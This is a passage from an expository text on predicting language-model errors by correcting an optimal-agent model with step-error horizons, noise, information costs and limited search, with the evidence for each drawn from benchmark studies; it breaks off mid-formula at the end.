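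In chess, a depth limit correctly predicts that adding search will make a network stronger and that long forced wins will be harder for it to find. The network that Miłosz and colleagues started from solved 93.9% of a general set of puzzles but only 77% of the mates in four. A depth limit does not predict that a network that can often look further ahead will miss a mate in one or two moves. To predict those errors, the model of the network must also include its preference for safe moves.

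The training target can also cause failures in chess that look like short lookahead. The network of Ruoss and colleagues sometimes fails to win from a winning position. Its training data scored every forced mate as 100%, so a mate in three looked no better than a mate in five. The network can therefore switch between winning plans from move to move until it draws or even loses. Reducing *d* might reproduce some of this behaviour, but a predictor who knows about the scoring can expect it at any depth.

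## Errors that build up over long tasks

Even with a complete plan, a system has to carry out every step of a long task, and one mistake can spoil the result. The optimal-agent model predicts the same success on a thousand easy steps as on one, because an optimal agent that can do one can do them all. The simplest correction is to assume a small chance of error at each step.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

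Suppose a network gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened earlier, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing *t* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *t* times, or *p*^*t*. To find the horizon length, which is the number of steps it can complete with probability *s*, we set *p*^*t* = *s* and take logarithms:

horizon length = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

For a 50% success rate, a step accuracy of 0.99 gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 0.999 gives 693. For an 80% success rate, the horizons are only 22 and 223 steps.

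When *p* is close to 1, the horizon at one half is about 0.69/(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the horizon grows quickly. Improving from 99% to 99.5% barely changes a score on single questions, but it raises the horizon from 69 steps to 138.

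The formula assumes that *p* is constant, which hides differences between tasks. If a network has a step accuracy of 0.999 on half of its tasks and 0.9 on the other half, the average is about 0.95, and the formula predicts 7% success over 50 steps. The actual success rate is 48%, because the network completes nearly all the easier tasks.

It also assumes that errors are independent, which hides clustering. With an average of one error per hundred steps, independent errors leave 37% of hundred-step runs without any. If errors come in groups of five at the same average rate, there is only one group per five hundred steps on average, and about 82% of hundred-step runs have no errors.

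If we assume that a network never fixes its mistakes, we miss how much checking its work lengthens the tasks it can complete. A network that makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of those errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it has a 50% chance of completing a task of 693 steps without an uncorrected error, instead of 69.

One can test the formula without knowing *p*, because it implies the horizon at 50% success is always 3.1 times the horizon at 80%. A smaller ratio suggests the error rate rises during the task, and a larger one suggests some tasks are much easier than others. In Claude Fable 5's letter counting, the ratio was only about 1.01.

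### Failing with the plan in hand

Sinha and colleagues tested how long a model can keep carrying out a task when it doesn't have to work out what to do. They gave it a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running sum and report the new total. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7. The task tests only execution because the words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge.

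The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. Reaching that point in 15 turns corresponds to a constant accuracy of only about 95.5%.

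First-step accuracy overstates the models' ability in this task because the sum starts at zero, so the first answer is just the number in the dictionary. When Sinha and colleagues tested looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers as separate tasks, the models were almost perfect at both over long runs. When the models had to add given numbers to a running sum, their accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Someone who measured each skill alone would therefore have expected the models to stay accurate for much longer.

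Larger models lasted more turns before failing, even though the smaller ones could already do a single step. Sampling many answers per turn from Gemma 3 12B and taking the most common one helped only slightly, using about as many tokens as a chain of thought would have needed, so parallel attempts could not replace written reasoning.

### Separating the effect of past errors from the effect of length

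The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. The growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could explain this, and in ordinary runs the two usually increase together.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and chose what share of these were wrong. They scored only the latest update, so a model that correctly added the new number to a wrong total got credit. A hypothetical model might be 99% accurate at turn 1, 90% accurate at turn 100 after a fully correct history, and 60% accurate at turn 100 after a history in which half the answers are wrong. The 9-point drop comes from length, since there are no errors to copy. The further 30-point drop comes from the errors, since the length is the same. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves,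 the difference can't arise from some runs being harder than others.

The experiment found both effects. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But those models still became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models tend to continue text in likely ways, and after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

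Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training with rewards may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The setup also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and the reasoning they wrote did not refer back to earlier answers. Asking ordinary Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not fix the problem. This test is harder to interpret, though, because the researchers had to invent the faulty reasoning as well as the faulty answers.

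Asking models to check their earlier totals helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled its context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better, but this is possible only because the running sum depends on nothing older than the last total.

Self-conditioning makes recovery from a mistake less likely in tasks that allow recovery. It does not shorten the horizon if the horizon counts only runs without any mistake, because the history contains no errors to copy until the first mistake, and by then the run has already failed. It can still bias an estimate of *p* that averages accuracy over whole runs. Turns that follow a mistake lower the average, so the formula predicts too short a horizon.

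Self-conditioning is harder to measure in practical tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of language-model agents and judged that about 20% resembled self-conditioning in GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are rough because an agent that repeats a mistake may not know what else to try.

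### How far written reasoning extends execution

In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave all the words at once and looked for the longest list that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model they tested could handle more than six words, not even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. With reasoning, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5, all released in 2025.

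If each model's step accuracy was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet made about one in 2,000. Both would have scored close to 100% on a short test, so the difference between them would have been almost invisible.

A network could learn to add a list of numbers in parallel, so the researchers repeated the test by having models multiply chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which probably requires sequential steps. Without reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices. Reasoning again helped a lot, so a shortage of run-time compute explains much of the failure in both versions of the test.

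### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on puzzles that can be made larger by adding disks, checkers, blocks or passengers. They compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On the largest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The researchers concluded that reasoning models collapse later but have the same fundamental limitations.

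If the solution grows quickly, we should expect a small, constant error rate to produce an apparent collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, *n* disks require at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the task.

| Disks | Moves | Success if *p* = 0.99 | Success if *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 86% | 99% |
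| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

Sinha and colleagues favour this explanation. They argue that the failures in the puzzle study were in execution, because the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong.

The running-sum experiment shows that a model can fail to carry out a plan it has been given. It doesn't show that this caused the failures in the puzzles, where the models also had to find the plan. Self-conditioning is also a doubtful explanation for the reasoning models' failures, because the reasoning models in the running-sum task did not show it. Knowing where the first mistakes occurred would help separate bad execution from a bad plan. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should be equally likely at every move a model reaches. If the plan was at fault, first mistakes should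 be concentrated at the moves where a wrong choice is tempting.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, raises different objections. One is that models may have stopped because the full list of moves would not fit into their output. At ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, so even a network that never made a mistake could fail. Another is that some of the puzzles had no solution. An optimal agent would fail those too, so failures on them come from a mistake in the test rather than from overprediction.

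The reply also argues that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but needs only a simple rule, while a puzzle with a short solution may require a long search. A limit measured in moves on one puzzle therefore doesn't carry over to another.

The collapse is still good evidence against expecting optimal play on long puzzles, provided that the puzzles are solvable and the answer fits within the output limit. But it is weak evidence that the models could not reason about the puzzles, because they may have had a correct plan and made mistakes carrying it out. If execution is the problem, a model should do much better when it can write a program to produce the moves, whereas if it has no correct plan, the program will also be wrong.

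Tools did help greatly in a related test. Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found that models reached 76 to 94% accuracy on a task of tracking changes when they could use tools, but 17 to 42% with written reasoning alone. Across 12 models and eight kinds of task, unaided accuracy fell below one half after 19 to 31 steps. Yiu explains this with an error rate that grows with depth, which adds a term in *t*² to the exponent:

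ln(success) = −(*a* · *t* + *b* · *t*²).

If the *t*² term dominates, the horizon at 50% success is only about 1.8 times the horizon at 80%, instead of 3.1 times.

Yiu attributes the limit to the architecture, partly because fine-tuning on ideal solutions raised accuracy by less than three percentage points. This is weak evidence, because the small networks failed to learn multiplication from ordinary training even though their architecture was suitable. The limit of 19 to 31 steps also can't be general, because GPT-5 added more than 2,000 numbers in the running-sum test.

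### The same network has different horizons

A constant error rate fits some tasks well. *seqBench* (2025), a test with an adjustable number of reasoning steps, found that the success rate fell by about the same proportion with each added step. The fitted curves imply a horizon of about 59 steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about one step for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

Horizons also vary widely between tasks for a single model. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three kinds of task, with 5 to 50 steps each. The models had to follow rotations and swaps on a 3 × 3 grid, update seven variables that always had to hold different digits, or follow a changing network of alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each new link could imply others. The researchers fitted one per-step accuracy to each combination of model and task. The table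 gives the resulting horizons at one half, with the fitted step accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 (0.929) | 53 (0.987) | 5 (0.863) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 (0.930) | 14 (0.950) | 2 (0.736) |
| DeepSeek | 9 (0.924) | 15 (0.955) | 2 (0.684) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 (0.634) | 3 (0.767) | no reliable estimate |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 (0.688) | 2 (0.634) | no reliable estimate |

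The results vary partly because a step means different things in different tasks. After one new alliance, the model may have to update many of the 45 pairs of agents, which is far more work than changing one variable. The models are also older, and none specialised in reasoning, so the numbers are a poor guide to current systems.

The formula closely fits Claude's results on the variables. It predicts 52% success at 50 steps, and Claude got 55%. It fits the grid results much less closely, predicting 48% at ten steps and 2.5% at 50, where Claude got 25% and 10%. With 40 trials at each length, chance is unlikely to explain the difference at ten steps. We would expect the early drop and long tail if some grids were much easier than others. Lucky answers may also have contributed, since 21% of Claude's correct answers on the grid came after incorrect working.

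Chapra and colleagues regard *p*^*t* as optimistic because one error makes later errors more likely. That argument fails if the first error ruins the task. Their step accuracy is the chance of a correct update when everything so far is correct, so errors after the first do not affect it.

The paper suggests, but doesn't claim to prove, that the alliances task exposes a limit of the architecture. Claude solved none of 20 problems with 15 updates each, and making it restate every relationship after each update did not help. But labelling each agent's position in the output raised its score to 20%, which a change of format alone would not have done if the architecture made the task impossible.

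*LongCoT* tests longer reasoning on 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem has a short statement and a checkable answer, but the solution is a network of dependent steps that can take tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Leading models could do each step separately, but at the benchmark's release GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would score 9.8% on tasks of about 231 steps, so a low score is compatible with very good individual steps. Unlike the running-sum task, however, LongCoT doesn't supply the plan, so models may also fail by choosing the wrong steps or losing track of which ones remain.

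Organising the work differently can raise a model's score without changing the model. *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)* reports results on an easier version of the benchmark, where GPT-5.2 solved 38.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 13.0% to 45.4% in a system that lets a model call itself on parts of a problem. In the benchmark's original tests, such systems had mostly done worse than the model alone. Predicting a score therefore requires knowing the system around the model as well as the model.

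### How soon a measured limit goes out of date

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures horizons in human working time instead of steps, which avoids having to define a step. A model's horizon is the human completion time at which its success rate is one half. A horizon of 27 hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, not that the model works for 27 hours. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes this method, which resembles the one Ward and colleagues used for answers without written reasoning.

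In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

A limit fitted to one network stays valid for that network as long as the prompt, the tools and the allowance for reasoning stay the same, but it is out of date for a newer network. At METR's rate, the leading models' horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months, 3.2 in six months and 10 in a year. If *p*^*t* holds, a tenfold increase in the horizon means the error rate has fallen to about a tenth of its earlier value.

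A predictor can use the trend in the horizon *H*, the task length at which the success rate is 50%, to update the forecast. With a constant error rate, success on a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*H*). A task that takes a person 108 hours is four times the 27-hour horizon, so the predicted success rate is 6%. After two more doublings of the horizon, or about seven months, it would be 50%, and after another two it would be 84%. A forecast still based on the 27-hour horizon would by then be far too low.

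The trend can also change. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues cited a doubling time of seven months from METR's earlier work. At that rate, one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the reported maximum. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The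 reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

Progress has been more uneven on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training with rewards is easier when a computer can check the answer, so a time horizon measured on checkable tasks may greatly overstate the length of other tasks that models can complete.

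*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted scores on a general index of AI capability into METR horizons, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Taken at face value, the 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's rate. Measuring the wrong kind of task could therefore mislead a predictor more than using a year-old measurement of the right kind.

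## Correcting the model with noise, a cost of thinking or a limited search

The formula *p*^*t* suits tasks in which every step has one right answer and a single mistake spoils the result. In many other tasks, some mistakes do more harm than others and some good options are harder to find. Three corrections account for these differences while keeping the goal of the optimal-agent model. One adds noise to the agent's choices, another penalizes the agent for departing from its habits, and the third limits how long it searches.

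Suppose an agent in a maze can leave by an exit worth 10 or an exit worth 6, and walking carries no penalty. An optimal agent always takes the exit worth 10. The corrections differ in when they predict the agent will take the exit worth 6.

### Adding noise

The Boltzmann model makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(*a*) = exp(β · U(*a*)) / Σ exp(β · U(*a*′)),

where U(*a*) is the value of action *a* and the sum runs over all the available actions. When β is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach the optimum. With β at 0.5, the better exit is exp(0.5 × 4), or 7.4, times as likely as the other, so the agent takes it with probability 0.88. If the other exit were worth 9 instead of 6, this would fall to 0.62.

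Under this model, an action that loses return *L* relative to the best action is exp(−β*L*) times as likely as the best action, so mistakes that lose little return should be more frequent than mistakes that lose a lot. Whatever the value of β, a worse action can never be more likely than a better one, so the model is wrong about any network that usually picks the worse of two options.

The prediction also depends on how many options the predictor counts. If the predictor counts ten exits worth 6 instead of only one, the predicted probability of taking the exit worth 10 drops from 0.88 to 0.42.

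Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, give two reasons not to treat β as a measure of how rational a network is. First, the value of β depends on the units, so if we scored the exits as 100 and 60, β would have to be 0.05 to give the same prediction. Second, β depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's choice of tokens is. Raising the temperature can lower the fitted β without changing the network.

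Their own results show that a noise model may add little. In one of their games, each player privately received a number from 1 to 6, claimed to have at least that number, and could challenge the other player's claim. The seven language models they tested bluffed at rates from 11% to 73%. A language model's own bluffing rate predicted its held-out choices at least as well as any of the game-theoretic models they tried, including Boltzmann models in which the players allow for each other's noise. Rewording the game raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8% to at least 65%, but left Claude Haiku's near 59%. A β fitted under one prompt may therefore fail under another.

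Some of the apparent noise came from the test itself. A limit of 1,024 tokens caused some models to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed actions. A β fitted to those records would have reflected this software fault.

### Charging for departures from a default

The Boltzmann model has no place for habit, since two actions of equal value are always equally likely. The information-cost model adds a default policy P₀, which is what the agent does when it gives the decision no thought. The agent then chooses the policy P that maximises

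Σ P(*a*) · U(*a*) − (1/β) · D(P‖P₀).

The first term is the expected utility. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent departs from its default, and 1/β is the utility subtracted per unit of departure. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) proposed this as a theory of agents that must use resources to work out the best action.

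The best policy multiplies the default probability by the Boltzmann factor:

P\*(*a*) = P₀(*a*) · exp(β · U(*a*)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can rewrite the agent's objective as (1/β) · ln Z − (1/β) · D(P‖P\*). Only the second part depends on P, and it is largest when the divergence is zero, which means that P equals P\*. If the default treats all actions equally, the result is the Boltzmann model.

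Suppose habit takes the agent to the better exit only 10% of the time. With β at 0.5, the agent now goes there 45% of the time instead of 88%. Habit alone would earn 6.4 on average. The new policy earns 7.8, or 7.0 after a penalty of 0.8 for departing from habit. Always taking the better exit would earn 10, but the penalty would be 4.6, leaving 5.4, which is less than the agent would get from habit alone.

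One could also limit the departure directly instead of penalizing it. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) shows that the two versions are equivalent for a given decision, because every limit corresponds to some penalty rate. Their predictions differ when the stakes change. If the exits were worth 20 and 12, an agent with the same penalty rate would take the better one 86% of the time, while an agent with the same limit would still take it 45% of the time.

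For many language models, the default policy is a real network that a predictor may be able to run. Developers often fine-tune a model to maximise a reward minus a penalty for diverging from the original model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the network may exploit errors in the reward. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that this training approximates a Bayesian update, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the best policy for this objective in the same form as P\* above, but uses β for the weight on the penalty itself.

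Suppose the original model gives a certain answer one time in 1,000, and that answer earns one point more than every other. If the penalty weight on departing from the original model is 1, the best policy gives that answer about 0.3% of the time, and if the weight is 0.1, it does so 96% of the time. The formula describes the policy that training aims for, which training may not reach. The developers also choose the penalty weight, so it doesn't measure how difficult a particular decision is for the network.

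The bias towards common answers in the earlier letter-counting example has the same form. The default there is how often each number appears in text, which a Boltzmann model leaves out.

A related model, rational inattention, penalizes the agent for gathering information about its situation. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) applies it to language models and gives conditions for checking whether a language model's choices are consistent with rational inattention. The analyst observes only the situations and the actions, so passing the check means that some combination of goal and information penalty could explain the choices, though many other combinations might explain them too.

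### Stopping a search early

Both formulas leave out how hard the better exit is to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) point out in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that the Boltzmann model uses the true value of an action but ignores the work needed to discover it. The model therefore gives the better exit a probability of 0.88 whether that exit is around the corner or at the far end of the maze.

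A limited-search model runs a search procedure and stops it when the inference budget runs out. Suppose the agent looks five steps ahead and can see the exit worth 6. It takes the exit worth 10 if that exit is four steps away, but if it is nine steps away, the agent misses it and takes the exit worth 6.

The budget can also vary from one occasion to the next:

P(*a*) = Σ P(*b*) · P(*a* | search stopped after *b* steps),

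where the sum runs over the possible budgets *b*. An agent that looks five steps ahead on 70% of occasions and ten steps on the rest would take the exit at nine steps 30% of the time.

Jacob and colleagues developed a way to fit this model to behaviour, called a latent inference budget model, that estimates the budgets and the agent's goal together. A predictor who ignored the budget might see the agent walk away from the exit worth 10 and conclude that it prefers the other one. Fitting is computationally practical if the search is an anytime algorithm, which can stop at any point and still give an answer. A single run up to the largest budget passes through all the smaller ones, so the predictor doesn't have to start a new search for each.

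The first test of the method used mazes with five exits and synthetic agents with search budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The method predicted 44% of the agents' next moves in held-out positions, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model's fitted β was about the same for all five agents, so it could not be used to distinguish short searches from long ones.

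However, the researchers had generated the agents' moves with the same model they then fitted. The test therefore shows that the method can recover a budget when the agent searches in the assumed way, but not that any real agent searches that way. The comparison also makes the method look better than it should, because the Boltzmann model did worse than picking one of the four directions at random, which should be right about 25% of the time.

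The limited-search model's advantage over the Boltzmann model almost disappeared on real human behaviour. In one test, a speaker described one of three colours and a listener had to pick it out. The budget was the number of steps of reasoning about how the other person would interpret the words. With players grouped by skill, the limited-search model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. With rounds grouped by difficulty, the limited-search model did slightly worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

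In chess, the budget was the number of positions that a search program examined before choosing a move. Budgets fitted to players grouped by rating predicted 44.17% of human moves. The alternative, a search model with an adjustable tendency to explore, predicted 43.77%. A search with a budget of 100 positions for everyone predicted 43.64%, and a network that imitated people without searching predicted 42.06%.

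The fitted budgets were more informative than these accuracies suggest. In chess they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. In the colour game, the weakest players appeared to use words literally, while stronger ones sometimes took the listener's point of view. A limited-search model may help show what limits an agent even when it hardly improves predictions of single moves.

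For language models, the predictor may have to limit the breadth of the search as well as its depth. In the four-in-a-row tournament, a search limited to one ply predicted moves better than the whole written tree. Chen and colleagues also predicted moves better when they scored only the moves a model had mentioned than when they ignored the written reasoning and scored every legal move, especially for models that mentioned few. The search budget also depends on the model's reasoning setting, since GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger search trees and won more games at its high setting than at its medium one.

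### Whether models reason longer when it pays

A fixed budget is a doubtful assumption for a model that decides for itself how long to reason. The theory of resource rationality, which comes from the study of people, suggests a replacement. An agent should choose the number of reasoning steps *n* that maximises

expected utility after *n* steps − *c* · *n*,

where *c* is the cost of a step. For example, if a right answer is worth 10 and another thousand tokens would raise the chance of getting it from 80 to 90%, those tokens are worth 1. The agent should write them only if they cost less than that.

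Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, tested whether language models behave this way without any reward for saving computation. Each problem gave the values (0 or 1) of several variables in a series of trials, along with the outcome of each trial. A stated rule, such as AND, produced the outcome from two of the variables, and the model had to work out which two.

A model can check one pair of variables at a time against all the trials, or it can go through the trials in order and cross out every pair that doesn't fit. Checking one pair at a time requires less memory, but the number of pairs grows from 3 with three variables to 120 with sixteen.

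How well crossing out works depends on the rule. Suppose four of eight variables are 1 in a trial whose outcome is 1. If the rule is AND, both hidden variables must be 1, so only 6 of the 28 pairs remain. If the rule is XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, 16 pairs remain.

The four models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and switched to crossing out as the number grew. They switched less for XOR and its opposite, where crossing out helps less, and the Qwen models hardly switched at all. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew in proportion to the number of variables and trials, and was longer for XOR. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from long reasoning by itself.

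The change of strategy is the better evidence for this, although the number of pairs and trials explained only a small part of it (a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 1 is a perfect fit). The growth in length is weak evidence, because any procedure that runs to the end takes longer when there is more to check. Hu and colleagues suggest, alternatively, that models may write more because they have trouble keeping track of intermediate results. DeepSeek-R1 stayed almost perfectly accurate throughout, so there is no sign that it gave up accuracy to save effort. A stronger test would change the cost of reasoning or the value of a right answer while leaving the problem the same.

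Other researchers doubt that models budget their reasoning well. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, argue that language models do not inherently know how much computation a task needs. They train models to estimate this before starting and to decide whether the problem is worth attempting, so that a fixed number of tokens can cover several problems. Chen and colleagues likewise describe language models as insensitive to how much computation reasoning takes. The letter-counting results are consistent with this, since models wrote far more when reasoning and typically gained nothing.

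A predictor can therefore let the budget grow with the work a problem requires, but has little reason to assume that the model will stop at the best moment.

### Whether corrections made for people fit language models

Economists and psychologists developed most of these corrections to explain human choices. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that they don't carry over to language models, at least in games. People depart from a game's theoretical solution because of constraints such as limited working memory and time pressure. A language model whose training data included the solution can retrieve it without calculating it, so these constraints don't affect it. In an unfamiliar game the model has to calculate, but Teo expects its errors to depend on its compute and context length, not on things that influence people, such as whether they know who the opponent is.

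Teo reports no new experiments, and some of the evidence in the paper counts against the argument. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, one of the best-known games, the theoretical solution is to defect, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a study that Teo cites, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, so the model was further from the solution than people were.

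Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) reply more directly in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*. They had four language models play all 144 games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. They then fitted seven models of human play to the results and tested the predictions on held-out games.

A model that combines noise with a limited depth of reasoning best predicted the choices of three of the language models and of people who had played the same games. In this model, a level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level responds to an opponent one level below, following the Boltzmann formula. The average fitted level was 1.0 to 1.2 for the three language models and 1.0 for people. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 2.1, though a similar model without the Boltzmann noise predicted its choices very slightly better.

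The form of the human correction therefore fits language models, but its parameter values do not always apply to them. When Ferraz and colleagues fitted a simpler Boltzmann model, the three language models responded about twice as strongly to differences in payoff as people did. GPT-OSS was also the only one of the four that reasoned in writing before it answered. Teo would expect its higher level if depth depends on compute, although GPT-OSS also differs from the others in architecture and training. Ferraz and colleagues caution that a fitted level describes a model's choices and does not show how many steps of reasoning it took.

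Some errors fit neither noise nor a limited depth of reasoning. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different action. In one game, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, and a level-5 player for 60.

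When the models were told how sophisticated their opponent was, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right level of reasoning only 49% of the time, but was within one level 99% of the time. Each step in its written reasoning was correct, but the model stopped one step too soon whenever the task required more than four levels.

Noise is a poor explanation for this. Against an opponent who asks for 60, the best request is 58, which earns 82. Asking for 70 earns 70, and asking for 60, the answer one level short, earns 60. Under a Boltzmann model, 70 would be a more common mistake than 60.

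A fixed limit on steps doesn't explain Sonnet's errors either. Sonnet carried out nine levels when the task required ten, so it could have carried out six when the task required six. Zhang and Sarkar described opponents up to level 4 in words and gave higher levels as numbers, so Sonnet may have misread the numbers. Gemma 4 31B did worse mainly at levels 9 and 10, which looks more like running out of steps.

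### Choosing a correction

It is worth recalculating the optimum from what the network could see before adding any correction. In another condition of Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, the models saw 30 earlier requests by the opponent instead of a description. When the opponent's usual request was 52, the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials, although the intended answer was 50. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on the level-0 default, which would suggest an information-cost model. But the opponent's requests varied, and the formula that generated them gives 52 only about 76% of the time. Asking for 70 was therefore the better choice, because it guaranteed 70, while asking for 50 would earn about 68 on average.

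If real errors remain, one can separately vary how much the options are worth and how hard they are to find. If the lesser exit's value rises from 6 to 9, the Boltzmann model predicts more mistakes, but an agent that takes the best exit it has found behaves as before. Moving the better exit from four steps away to nine leaves the Boltzmann model's predictions unchanged, but an agent that looks five steps ahead now misses it. The table extends this to other patterns.

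| Pattern of errors | Correction to try | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap mistakes are common and expensive ones rare | Boltzmann model | Change the cost of a mistake and see whether the same β still fits |
| Errors favour a familiar answer, even when it is clearly worse | Information-cost model | Measure the default separately, for example in the model before fine-tuning |
| Performance is good up to some depth and then drops, whatever the stakes | Limited search | Keep the values the same and make the best option harder to find |
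| Performance drops with depth, and choices among the options found are also erratic | Limited search with Boltzmann choice | Compare it with each correction alone on held-out cases |
| Reasoning gets longer on larger problems | A budget that grows with the task | Change the stakes without changing the problem |
| Errors are off by the same amount at every level, or change with the wording | None of these | Test how the network interprets the task |

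A limited-search model requires the most decisions from the predictor, who has to choose a search procedure, a way of scoring unfinished lines and a limit on the search. The choice of procedure may already be a guess about the network's mechanism. If the limited-search model predicts held-out cases no better than a Boltzmann model, the Boltzmann model is preferable for prediction because it is simpler. Both should also predict better than a baseline which assumes that the network will keep choosing each option as often as it has so far. None of the game-theoretic models beat that baseline in the bluffing game.

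## Correcting the model with measured abilities

Each of these corrections requires a value for β, a default policy or a search budget, which the predictor often has to fit to the same kind of behaviour they are trying to predict. A predictor can instead test each ability a task requires separately, then work out how well an agent with those abilities could do the whole task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) did this for eight language models in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They compared each model with an agent that had the same weaknesses but otherwise did everything right.

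### Measuring performance against ability

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

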